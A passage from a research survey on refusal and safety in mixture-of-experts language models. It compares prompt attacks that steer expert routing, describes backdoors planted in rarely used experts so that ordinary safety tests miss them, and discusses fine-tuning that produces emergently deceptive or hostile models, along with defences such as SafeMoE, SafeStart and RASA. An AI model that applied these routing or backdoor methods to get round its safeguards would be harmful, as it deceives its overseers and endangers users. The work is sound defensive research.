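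The difference between training and suppression could plausibly explain this. Training an expert affects only the tokens that pass through it, so training a heavily used expert has more influence on the answer. Suppressing an expert matters only if the others cannot make up for its loss. A heavily used expert with a close substitute would therefore be a good choice for training, even though suppressing it would have little effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the refusal-loss scores pick out experts that affect the wording of refusals or general text quality. The cause is uncertain because their comparison covers only one model and their gradient score does not subtract a score for ordinary prompts.

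Gradients and frequency sometimes identify similar experts. Liang and colleagues also ranked OLMoE's experts by integrated gradients, which estimates influence by adding up gradients over a series of steps. The overlap between these experts and RASA's (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.58 to 0.66, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. Retraining either set worked about equally well. RASA's frequencies come from matched pairs of answered and refused requests. This may be why they agree better with a measure of influence than frequencies from unrelated harmful and harmless prompts do.

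### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

The attack success rates reported by the scores' inventors are not a reliable basis for ranking the scores, because the reported rates differ between papers even for models that nobody has attacked, most clearly for OLMoE.

| Study | Harmful requests | Judge | Requests OLMoE answered with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 0% |
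| Jiang, Huang and colleagues | JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct | HarmBench classifier | 4% |
| Marbut and colleagues | JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | 64% |
| Siddiky and colleagues | AEGIS2.0 | People | 66% |

The choice of requests cannot explain all of this variation, because two of the studies used JailbreakBench with GPT-4o as the judge and got 0 and 64 per cent. Researchers have used at least two versions of OLMoE's chat model, from September 2024 and January 2025, and studies that use the same judge can give it different instructions.

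Automatic judges also score the same replies differently. Zhang and colleagues applied six automatic criteria to the 150 replies they had labelled by hand, and the success rate ranged from 51 to 81 per cent, compared with 59 per cent under the hand labels. Llama Guard 4 counted as successes 30 replies that had been labelled as failures by hand. Liang and colleagues avoided its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, because of reports that it misses successful jailbreaks. A correction that suits one judge could therefore be wrong for another.

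Random variation in the judge is a much smaller problem. When Marbut and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on the same replies, all three labels agreed in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. Judges disagree mainly because they differ on what counts as a harmful answer.

Broken output also makes it harder to judge whether a method has found the experts that matter. When Marbut and colleagues steered models using routing-selected experts, 27 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's replies and 36 per cent of Mixtral's neither refused nor answered. Siddiky and colleagues found no degraded replies in their experiments. Useless replies count as successes if a study measures only the fall in refusals, but not if it requires a usable answer. This probably helps explain why SteerMoE lost most of its successes under Zhang and colleagues' strict criterion.

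### A shared test of the scores

A fair comparison would compute every score on the same model versions, using the same ranking prompts and matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Researchers could then check the rankings by switching off each expert in turn and measuring how much refusal changes on new prompts. OLMoE has 1,024 routed experts, so testing 100 prompts would require 102,400 runs. That is practical if researchers only measure the probability that each reply opens with a refusal. Models that reason before answering would need to generate full replies, which takes much more compute.

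Switching off experts one at a time would miss those that can replace each other. Testing every pair of experts in OLMoE would take 523,776 tests, so researchers would have to sample pairs and larger groups. The random groups used for comparison should match the selected groups in count, traffic and depth, and no comparison has yet matched all three at once.

The study should also use the same rankings to choose experts for suppression, steering and retraining, because results so far suggest that the best score may differ between these interventions. Before and after each intervention, it would report how many replies were refusals, usable harmful answers or broken text, using a judge whose labels had been checked against human labels. It would also need to measure over-refusal and general ability.

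If one score predicted the measured effects across models and all three interventions, developers would have good reason to use it to choose which experts to protect. If the best score differed by intervention, they would need to choose experts according to the attack they expected. If matched random groups of experts had nearly as much effect as the top-ranked experts, the claim that refusal depends on a few experts would be much weaker.

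## Whether someone with only a prompt can steer the routing

Customers of a hosted model cannot change its router or weights, but their prompts influence which experts run. If a prompt can send a harmful request along a route that avoids refusal, anyone with an account can exploit that weakness.

Two papers from May 2026 test whether someone with only a prompt can steer the routing. In both, the researchers prepared text on an open-weight model, where they could see the router's scores, and then added it to harmful requests as an ordinary user would. Such an attacker needs a model's weights to prepare the text but not to use it. Some companies host open-weight models, so their customers could download the same model and prepare the text on it. For a closed model, an attacker has to prepare the text on a related open model and hope that it still works.

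### What a change of words changes

Text is a blunter tool than direct control of the router, because the experts read the same vector as the router does. Let *M*(*x*, *S*) be the output of an MoE layer when the set of experts *S* processes the vector *x*. If added text changes the vector to *x′* and the chosen set to *S′*, the layer's output changes by

$$M(x',S') - M(x,S) = \bigl[M(x',S') - M(x',S)\bigr] + \bigl[M(x',S) - M(x,S)\bigr]$$

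The first bracket is the effect of running different experts, and the second is the effect of giving the original experts a different vector. Attention also reads the changed vectors. A jailbreak can therefore shift the routing and succeed even if the shift didn't cause the success.

### Results on models the attacker can inspect

*RouteHijack* optimised text to steer routing away from experts that run more during refusals and towards those that run more during harmful answers, and to make refusal words less likely at the start of the reply. It used one piece of text per model for all requests. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the average attack success rate over seven models rose from 7.1 to 69.3 per cent. GCG, an older method that optimises text to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, reached 21.9 per cent. Adding *RouteHijack*'s text to ordinary test questions lowered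 average accuracy only from 73.2 to 71.9 per cent.

In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the routing while also pushing the model towards an agreeing reply, as GCG does. Both groups tested GCG and their own method on the same versions of five models, using requests from StrongREJECT.

| Model | GCG, *RouteHijack* test | RouteHijack | GCG, Fei and colleagues' test | Misrouter |
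|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 71% | 0% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6% | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32% | 75% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21% | 87% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 79% | 89% | 53% | 63% |
| Average | 28% | 71% | 35% | 43% |

GCG's results differ so much between the two papers that the "3.2 times" figure depends as much on how well GCG worked in one set of tests as on routing. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, adding pressure on the routing gained only about 8 points over GCG on these models.

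The results for Qwen3 are the hardest to reconcile, since one routing-aware method got answers to 71 per cent of requests and the other to 5 per cent. Fei and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, while *RouteHijack* checked doubtful cases with a second classifier and by hand. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 66 percentage points, so success probably depends heavily on how each group optimised its text. A low success rate from one method is therefore poor evidence that a model's routing is safe from prompt-based attacks.

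### Transfer to related models

The 69.3 per cent average is for models whose routers the attacker could read. *RouteHijack* also tested the same text on five related models, where the average ASR rose from 27.7 to 61.2 per cent. Excluding the coding version of Qwen1.5-MoE, which rarely refused even without the text, the average rose from about 12 to 53 per cent. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering was the most resistant, with its ASR rising from 0.6 to 27.8 per cent.

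These models share most of their training history with the model the researchers used to prepare the text. Fine-tuning usually starts from the existing weights, so each expert in the new model corresponds to one in the old model and may still function in much the same way.

In tests by Fei and colleagues, Misrouter's routing-aware text and GCG's text both kept most of their effect on fine-tuned models, but GCG's kept slightly more. Misrouter's average ASR on AdvBench fell from 43 per cent on the six original models to 38 per cent on their fine-tuned versions, while GCG's fell from 31 to 29 per cent. These results do not support the researchers' argument that routing-aware text should transfer better than GCG's because routing is a simpler target than a model's whole output.

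### Transfer to hosted services

Fei and colleagues then tested text prepared on open models against six hosted services. They used it alone and with FFA, an existing jailbreak that rewrites the request and does not deliberately use routing. Each pair of figures in the table gives the AdvBench result first, then the StrongREJECT result.

| Hosted service | Misrouter alone | FFA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
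| GPT-4o mini | 0% / 2% | 2% / 5% | 18% / 5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 6% / 8% |
| Phi-4 | 6% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% / 8% | 92% / 93% | 96% / 93% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 8% / 5% | 20% / 28% | 26% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% / 3% | 96% / 83% | 96% / 85% |
| Average | 4% / 3% | 35% / 35% | 42% / 38% |

Used alone, the routing-aware text barely worked. Plain requests with no attack already succeeded between 1 and 2 per cent of the time.

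The paper's headline result is that the combined attack raises the success rate from 20.8 to 39.7 per cent. The 20.8 averages four older attacks, including GCG, which almost never worked on the hosted services. FFA alone averaged about 35 per cent, so adding the routing-aware text gained only about 5 percentage points. The percentages imply 50 AdvBench and 60 StrongREJECT requests per service, so the gain is about 30 extra answers out of 660. Eight of those came from GPT-4o mini on AdvBench, and the same service showed no gain on StrongREJECT.

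It is also unclear how much of this small gain involves routing. Fei and colleagues list the number of experts for the open models but not for the hosted services, and OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o mini. Phi-4 appears to be a dense model. If so, it has no router to steer, and its rise from 0 to 10 per cent on AdvBench must have another cause. The hosted tests also lack an important control, FFA with added text optimised only for compliance, so any optimised text might have produced the same gain.

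Even where a hosted service does use an MoE model, the open model may be only distantly related to it. Fei and colleagues prepared the text for DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-MoE, a much smaller and older model. Unlike the experts in a fine-tuned copy, those in DeepSeek-MoE do not correspond individually to the experts in DeepSeek-V3. The text could still affect similar internal features in both models, but the researchers could not check this because the services do not reveal their routing.

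The results from hosted models are therefore weak evidence that a customer can steer a closed model's router. The risk is greater for a service built on an open-weight model or a fine-tuned version of one, because both groups' text worked much better on such models. The company's instructions and filters could still block requests that succeed on the model alone.

### Whether the routing change causes the compliance

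Both methods combine pressure on the routing with ordinary pressure towards compliance. Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of pressure on Qwen1.5-MoE and scored how close the routing came to their target, with lower scores meaning closer. With no attack, the score on AdvBench was 3.95.

| What the added text was optimised for | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | Routing score, AdvBench |
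|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance alone | 76% | 63% | 3.91 |
| Routing alone | 36% | 22% | 3.52 |
| Both, simplest combination | 88% | 73% | 3.91 |
| Both, best combination | 96% | 80% | 3.78 |

Optimizing a prompt only to change the routing has some effect, since the model answered none of the AdvBench requests without an attack. Optimizing only for compliance had about two to three times as much effect, even though it left the routing almost unchanged. The simplest combination of the two had the same routing score as compliance alone, but its attack success rate on AdvBench was 12 points higher. More than half of the combined method's gain therefore appeared without any measured improvement in the routing. The routing term may help the search find better text for some other reason.

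Human-written jailbreaks also indicate that a favourable routing score is not enough to make Qwen3 comply. One set of these prompts lowered the score from 13.52 to 9.45, whereas Misrouter lowered it only to 11.98, but the model still answered none of the AdvBench requests.

The ablations in *RouteHijack* give less information about the cause. Without the pressure against refusal words, the average ASR fell from 69.3 to 29.1 per cent. The routing terms alone raised it by 22 points over no attack, and the pressure against refusal words added another 40. The ablations don't include a run with only the pressure against refusal words. An ASR of 60 per cent in that run would mean that routing adds little, while 15 per cent would mean that routing is essential to the result.

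Two other ablations partly fill the gap. In the first, the researchers chose the target experts by their activity on prompts instead of answers and changed nothing else. The average ASR was 30.5 per cent, so the choice of experts mattered a great deal. In the second, they stopped pushing the routing away from experts that are active during refusals. The average ASR fell to 7.1 per cent, but most replies from six of the seven models were incoherent or off topic, so the low figure is weak evidence about refusal. In Mixtral, which remained mostly coherent, the ASR fell from 75.1 to 32.8 per cent.

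These results are the paper's best evidence that pressure on the routing contributes something, but they do not show that the refusal disappears because different experts run. Text that lowers an expert's router logit, $w_i \cdot x$, moves $x$ away from $w_i$. If the expert runs mainly during refusals, $w_i$ may partly match the features that represent refusal. Lowering the logit would then weaken the refusal signal in the residual stream, where it is available to attention and every later layer. The model might comply for that reason even if the expert itself does nothing important.

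The number of experts that the attack had to target is also hard to reconcile with *RouteHijack*'s premise that safety depends on a few experts. When the attack targeted half as many experts, its average success rate fell to 17.0 per cent. If a handful of experts were decisive, the rate should have fallen less.

### What the measured shifts show

*RouteHijack* also measured routing before and during the reply. At the last token before the reply, the router's probability for the targeted refusal experts had fallen by an average of 29 per cent. If this fall caused the compliance, models with larger falls should generally have answered more requests. Across the seven models, the correlation was only about 0.25, but seven models are too few to rule out a stronger one.

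Hunyuan-A13B is the clearest exception. The probability it gave to refusal experts rose by about 5 per cent, yet it answered 72.2 per cent of the requests. The researchers suggest that the pressure against refusal words first led the model to begin its answer compliantly, and that the routing shifted afterwards. If so, compliance first caused the change in routing, which may then have helped to sustain the compliance.

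The experts' activity over the whole reply is even weaker evidence. Average use of the refusal experts fell by 23 per cent, and use of the experts linked to harmful answers rose by the same amount. But the researchers had defined these groups by comparing refusals with harmful answers, so any jailbreak that turned refusals into harmful answers should produce a similar shift, however it worked.

*RouteHijack* also tested SteerMoE, which controls the routing directly, on the same seven models, and SteerMoE's average ASR was 17.0 per cent. Direct control should exploit a weakness in the routing more easily than text can, so the much higher success of text suggests that it also acts in other ways. The comparison is imperfect because *RouteHijack* was testing an older method against its own, and it found that direct steering often produced gibberish.

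There is better evidence that expert choice can matter in some models. Fei and colleagues masked the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE that their full scoring method had marked for avoidance, without adding any text to the prompt. The attack success rate was 62 per cent on AdvBench and 77 per cent on StrongREJECT. So this model often stops refusing when it can't use certain experts, and text that steered a request away from those experts should have a similar effect. Text optimised for routing alone had a smaller effect, with success rates of 36 per cent on AdvBench and 22 per cent on StrongREJECT.

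A direct test would hold the routing fixed. Researchers would record which experts process a plain harmful request, then add the optimised text while forcing the model to use the recorded experts for the request and the start of the reply. If the model still complied, the attack would not need the change of experts. The reverse test would give the model the plain request but impose the routing from the successful attack. If the model then complied, changing the experts would be enough on its own to produce compliance. Neither paper's ablations include these tests. The closest result comes from the earlier experiments by Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, who altered internal vectors directly and got more compliance when they kept the routing close to the original.

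On current evidence, pressure on the routing makes some prompt attacks stronger, but ordinary pressure towards compliance contributes at least as much to their success. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) supplied the opening of the model's answer, without targeting the router, and got harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for direct requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an MoE model built on Kimi K3, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese news site IT Home.

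### Interference between users

A prompt can also affect the routing of other users' requests. A hosting company usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. Some MoE systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch, so one user's text may affect which experts are available for another user's text.

Fei and colleagues summarise two 2024 papers on this problem. Hayes and colleagues showed that a hostile request could worsen other users' answers or overload the experts. Yona and colleagues used the way requests affect one another to recover the text of another user's prompt. Neither attack was meant to make a model answer harmful requests.

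Whether the 2024 attacks work depends on how a system serves its MoE model. Top-k routing scores each token separately, so one user can push another user's tokens off an expert only if the system limits how many tokens each expert takes. Newer designs often have no such limit. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, for example, drops no tokens in training or in use.

### Backdoors in rarely used experts

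A prompt can steer routing much more reliably if someone has trained the model to respond to it. Such training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Fei and colleagues describe *BadMoE* (2025), in which an attacker fine-tunes a model so that a trigger activates experts that otherwise seldom run, and those experts produce the behaviour the attacker wants. According to the summary in *RouteHijack*, the model's general performance does not suffer.

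Triggering the backdoor takes only a prompt, but someone with access to the model's training must first have planted it. The main risk is therefore to people who download a fine-tuned model from a source they cannot check, and to customers of companies that host one. Because the altered experts rarely run without the trigger, ordinary safety tests could easily miss the backdoor, and further safety training might not remove it.

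## How fine-tuning and cheaper serving disturb safety

An MoE model can lose some of its safety without anyone attacking the router. Companies fine-tune models for their own work, compress them to save memory, and run fewer experts per token to answer faster. Any of these can change which experts process a harmful request, how much those experts contribute, or what they compute.

### Safety routing drift

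Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, compared how models route harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. They call the difference "safety routing drift". Let $p_i$ be the probability that the original model's router gives expert *i* at the last token of a harmful prompt *x*, and $q_i$ the probability after fine-tuning. The drift in one layer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

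$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The drift is zero when the probabilities stay the same and has no upper limit. A large drift does not necessarily mean different experts run. In the earlier four-expert example, raising the top logit from 2 to 4 gives a drift of about 0.37, although the same two experts still run, only with different weights. Raising the third logit to 1.1 swaps one of those experts for another but gives a drift of only about 0.02.

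Kim and colleagues tracked drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For benign fine-tuning, they used 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. For harmful fine-tuning, they mixed 5,000 dialogue summary examples with 500 harmful examples. During training, they measured the drift on JailbreakBench prompts and the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe. Both measures rose during benign fine-tuning and rose much more during harmful fine-tuning. They were strongly correlated, and the correlation was statistically significant.

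That correlation is weak evidence of causation. Fine-tuning moves a model further from its starting point with every step, so almost any measure of that distance would rise along with its harmfulness.

Kim and colleagues also argue that MoE models are particularly susceptible to harmful fine-tuning because they rely on routing. Tests with harmless training data don't clearly show that MoE models are more vulnerable. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four dense models and four related MoE models on mathematics, then had GPT-4.1 rate their replies to harmful requests. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of harmful replies rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points in the dense models and 3.6 in the MoE models. Nearly all of the MoE increase came from Mixtral, whose share rose by 14.2 points, more than the dense Mistral-7B's,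 while the other three MoE models changed by less than one point. After training on longer worked solutions, edited to remove careless reasoning, the average share fell by 2.9 points in the dense models but rose by 6.4 in the MoE models, again because of Mixtral.

### A penalty on drift

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is to penalise drift during fine-tuning. They call it SafeMoE, a name that another paper also uses. It adds a second term to the training loss:

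$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{|D_h|\,|\Lambda|}\sum_{x \in D_h}\sum_{l \in \Lambda} d_{l,\tau}(x)$$

Here $D_h$ is a set of 100 harmful prompts, Λ is the set of layers, and $d_{l,\tau}$ is the drift in layer *l* after dividing the logits by a constant τ. A τ below 1 sharpens the probabilities, which concentrates the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. Computing both terms at every step would be slow, so the method trains on the task and pauses to correct the routing, by default once per pass through the data.

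The table gives the percentage of replies to JailbreakBench prompts that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe. The first three models were trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and the other five were trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
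| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

The defence did worst on OLMoE trained to write database queries, where it cut unsafe replies from 64 to 17 per cent. Adding safe examples to the training data, a simpler defence that ignores the architecture, left 46 per cent of replies unsafe in OLMoE, 11 per cent in Qwen1.5-MoE and 25 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the summary task.

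The penalty added 17 seconds to an 809-second OLMoE training run, or about 2 per cent, and performance on the fine-tuning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Neither measure would reveal over-refusal. The penalty suits a hosted fine-tuning service, where the company running the fine-tuning can apply it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Whether drift causes the loss

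In their main tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers, using LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen weight matrices and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The routers and experts therefore kept their original weights, and routing drifted only because the changes to attention altered the routers' inputs.

So changing attention alone can remove most of a model's refusals, which is a problem for any defence that guards only the experts. This result does not establish how the refusals were lost. The altered vectors may have caused the router to send harmful requests to the wrong experts. But the experts and all later layers also take these vectors as input, so the refusal signal could have weakened there, and the routing could have changed at the same time without causing the loss.

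The penalty's success is consistent with both explanations. To restore the router's probabilities, training has to bring attention's output back towards the original on harmful prompts. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so the penalty can constrain this output along up to 63 directions in each of its 16 layers. The maximum is 63 rather than 64 because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If some of those directions carry part of the refusal signal, the penalty protects that part regardless of which experts run.

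Kim and colleagues' best evidence that routing matters to safety comes from a test on OLMoE in which fine-tuning could change every parameter, including those inside the experts. Their penalty, which holds the routing near the original, still cut unsafe replies from 58 to 2 per cent. But that fine-tuning did not target the experts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' RASET trains the ones that harmful requests already reach, so the penalty may not be enough against it.

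Changing only the routing can alter a model's behaviour, at least in principle. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze OLMoE's experts and trained only its routers, on data in which a trigger called for a particular behaviour. The model then produced that behaviour in about 99.8 per cent of triggered cases. Masking the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer cut the rate to about 23 per cent, while masking comparable experts had little effect. The behaviour was not a loss of refusal, and the training was designed to work through the router, so the result shows that routing drift can change behaviour but not that it does so in ordinary fine-tuning.

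Attention-only fine-tuning allows an unusually clean test of whether routing drift causes the loss of refusals, because it leaves the experts unchanged. Researchers could run the fine-tuned model while forcing it to use the original model's expert choices and weights for each harmful prompt. If refusals returned, drift caused the loss. They could also replace the router's matrix in the penalty with a random matrix of the same size. If that protected refusals equally well, the benefit would come from keeping the vectors stable rather than from routing.

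### Running fewer experts to save computation

An operator can lower *k*, the number of experts that run for each token, without changing the router or expert weights. This speeds up generation because the chip reads fewer expert weights from memory, and it takes a one-line change in common serving software. Operators choose *k* by its effect on accuracy.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how keeping only about two-thirds of the usual experts affects refusal. It gave models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside published jailbreaks. The table shows the attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

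| Model | Renormalises expert weights | ASR with all experts | Change with about two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | +6.6 points |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 points |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 points |

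The first three increases are statistically significant, while Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. The effect was small on plain requests, and Qwen1.5-MoE's rate did not change. Labellers who did not know which setting had produced each Qwen1.5-MoE reply found a 13.6-point rise in clearly harmful answers. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

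Renormalisation seems to explain much of the difference between models. Suppose a layer picks two experts with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.22, and the operator cuts *k* to one. Renormalisation gives the remaining expert a weight of 1, but without it the total weight falls from 0.83 to 0.61, so the experts add less to the residual stream.

Potraghloo and colleagues tested two effects of lowering *k* separately: running fewer experts and reducing the experts' total weight. Reducing the weights while running every expert raised the ASR in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusal therefore weakened because the experts as a group contributed less, not because a particular expert was missing. This is evidence against a strong form of the routing claim, since lowering *k* leaves the router's highest-ranked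 experts running.

### Why the start of the answer matters

Most of the damage from running fewer experts happens while the model reads the prompt and chooses its first token. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original reply at the first token. Running fewer experts only for the prompt and first token, then returning to the full number, still produced 91 per cent of the increase in harmful replies in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62 per cent in OLMoE.

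They traced this to the refusal direction. Running fewer experts moved the vector at the last prompt token along that direction, towards its position for harmless prompts. Moving it back removed 97 per cent of the first-token increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71 per cent in OLMoE, while moving it along random directions did not help. Imposing the same shift on the unmodified models reproduced 100 and 75 per cent of it, respectively. The experts evidently help to produce the refusal signal, but the first word depends largely on the total in the residual stream. This fits better with refusal being spread across the network than with it depending on a few experts.

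The fix, SafeStart, runs the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then the smaller number for the rest. Under the same jailbreak, it reduced the changes in ASR to −0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 in OLMoE. In batches of eight or 32 requests, it kept at least 85 per cent of the gain in generation speed.

The researchers then froze their settings and tried 889 new requests.

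| Model | Rise with fewer experts | Rise with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |

SafeStart also helped with more elaborate ways of choosing which experts to drop. LExI, which sets a different number of experts for each layer, raised OLMoE's attack success rate from 15.6 to 46.4 per cent, and SafeStart lowered it to 18.5 per cent.

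Protecting the opening of an answer fails when compliance is determined later. Some jailbreaks dictate the answer's first words or put the harmful task after harmless ones. Under a jailbreak that dictates the first words, Ling-lite's attack success rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points without it. In DeepSeek-MoE, which the researchers added later, the increase did not come from the first token. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks.

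When an operator changes the number of experts, a published jailbreak that used to fail can start to work more often. An ordinary user who tries it can benefit from this weakness without knowing that it exists.

### Pruning, merging and quantising

Operators can also shrink the stored model by deleting experts (pruning), merging similar ones, or storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* compares these methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Expert merging gave the least stable results for safety and fairness. Methods that compress experts were highly sensitive to how much safety data the researchers used. Quantisation was generally more stable but still changed the models' behaviour.

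A drop in accuracy does not reliably indicate a drop in safety. Potraghloo and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet the jailbreak's attack success rate on the 4-bit version fell by 8.5 points. General damage to the model therefore poorly explains why the attack success rate rose when they removed experts.

### Emergent misalignment

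Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. When narrow harmful training affects a model's general behaviour in this way, it is called emergent misalignment.

Sparse models might resist emergent misalignment, because training on code may leave experts that handle other text almost untouched. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* trained GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less emergent misalignment in the sparser models. But the three models come from different developers and differ in much besides sparsity. Even if misalignment decreased with sparsity across all three, that order would occur by chance one time in six.

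Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make larger MoE models less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained two versions of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how each pair completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both MoE, were consistently worse after the insecure code. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) scored 3.1 to 4.4 points lower than its secure-code version, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 to 1.2 points lower. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a fall in alignment in Qwen3-235B and in the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

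Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture, but their data cannot fully separate the two because every open model they tested above 200 billion parameters was an MoE model. They also measured size by total parameters. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters per token, so by active parameters it is smaller than the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in only one of two runs.

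Differences in testing make the studies even harder to combine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and that some tests do not separate misalignment from lost ability. Behavioural scores also cannot show whether the misalignment spread through routing, the experts or attention, so they do not support any of the three views over the others.

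Stopping training early may prevent much of the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any misalignment. Across the seven training runs that eventually produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task at the last point before it was detected, though one Qwen3-235B run had reached only 75 per cent. Early stopping can help a developer who trains on bad data by accident and tests the model along the way, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from continuing to train until the model is misaligned.

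## Defences that retrain the experts and the router

A penalty on routing changes can protect the refusals a model already has, but it does not correct experts that already help with harmful requests. Two methods retrain some of the experts as well as the router. RASA (Liang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the experts that successful jailbreaks tend to use. MESA (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) teaches refusal to a wider set of experts, so that an attacker has to bypass more of them.

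### The alignment shortcut

Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training can make an MoE model refuse more often without correcting its unsafe experts. The training loss depends only on the reply. If some experts already refuse reliably, training can lower the loss by routing harmful requests to them, without teaching the others to refuse. They call this an alignment shortcut.

In a toy example, each harmful request goes to one of two experts. Expert A refuses 95 per cent of the requests it receives, and expert B refuses 10 per cent.

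| Toy model | Requests sent to A | A refuses | B refuses | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| After the router learns to favour A | 90% | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Same model with the old routing restored | 50% | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| B repaired, old routing kept | 50% | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

The shortcut also strengthens itself. If A refuses a share *a* of its requests, B refuses a share *b*, and the router sends a share *p* to A, the overall refusal rate *R* is

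$$R = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial p} = a-b, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = 1-p$$

At first, shifting traffic towards A raises *R* at a rate of 0.85, while improving B raises it at a rate of 0.5. Once A receives 90 per cent of the requests, the rate for improving B falls to 0.1, so training does little to correct B. If a jailbreak then sent every request to B, the model would refuse only 10 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent if training had repaired B.

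### How RASA works

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim. In each pair, the model refuses the plain request but answers a jailbroken version of it. RASA rechecks the model's replies in each training round and drops a pair if the model answers the plain request or refuses the jailbreak.

The method then selects about 10 to 15 per cent of the experts at a time, favouring those that run more on the jailbroken prompts. It trains only these experts to refuse those prompts and freezes the router, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the router's weights. Another language model writes varied refusals as training targets, so that the experts don't memorise one stock reply.

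Next, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router. Let $\bar p_l^{\,\text{ref}}$ be the router's average probabilities in layer *l* over the refused prompts, and $\bar p_l^{\,\text{jail}}$ the average over the jailbroken ones. For a model with *L* layers, the loss is

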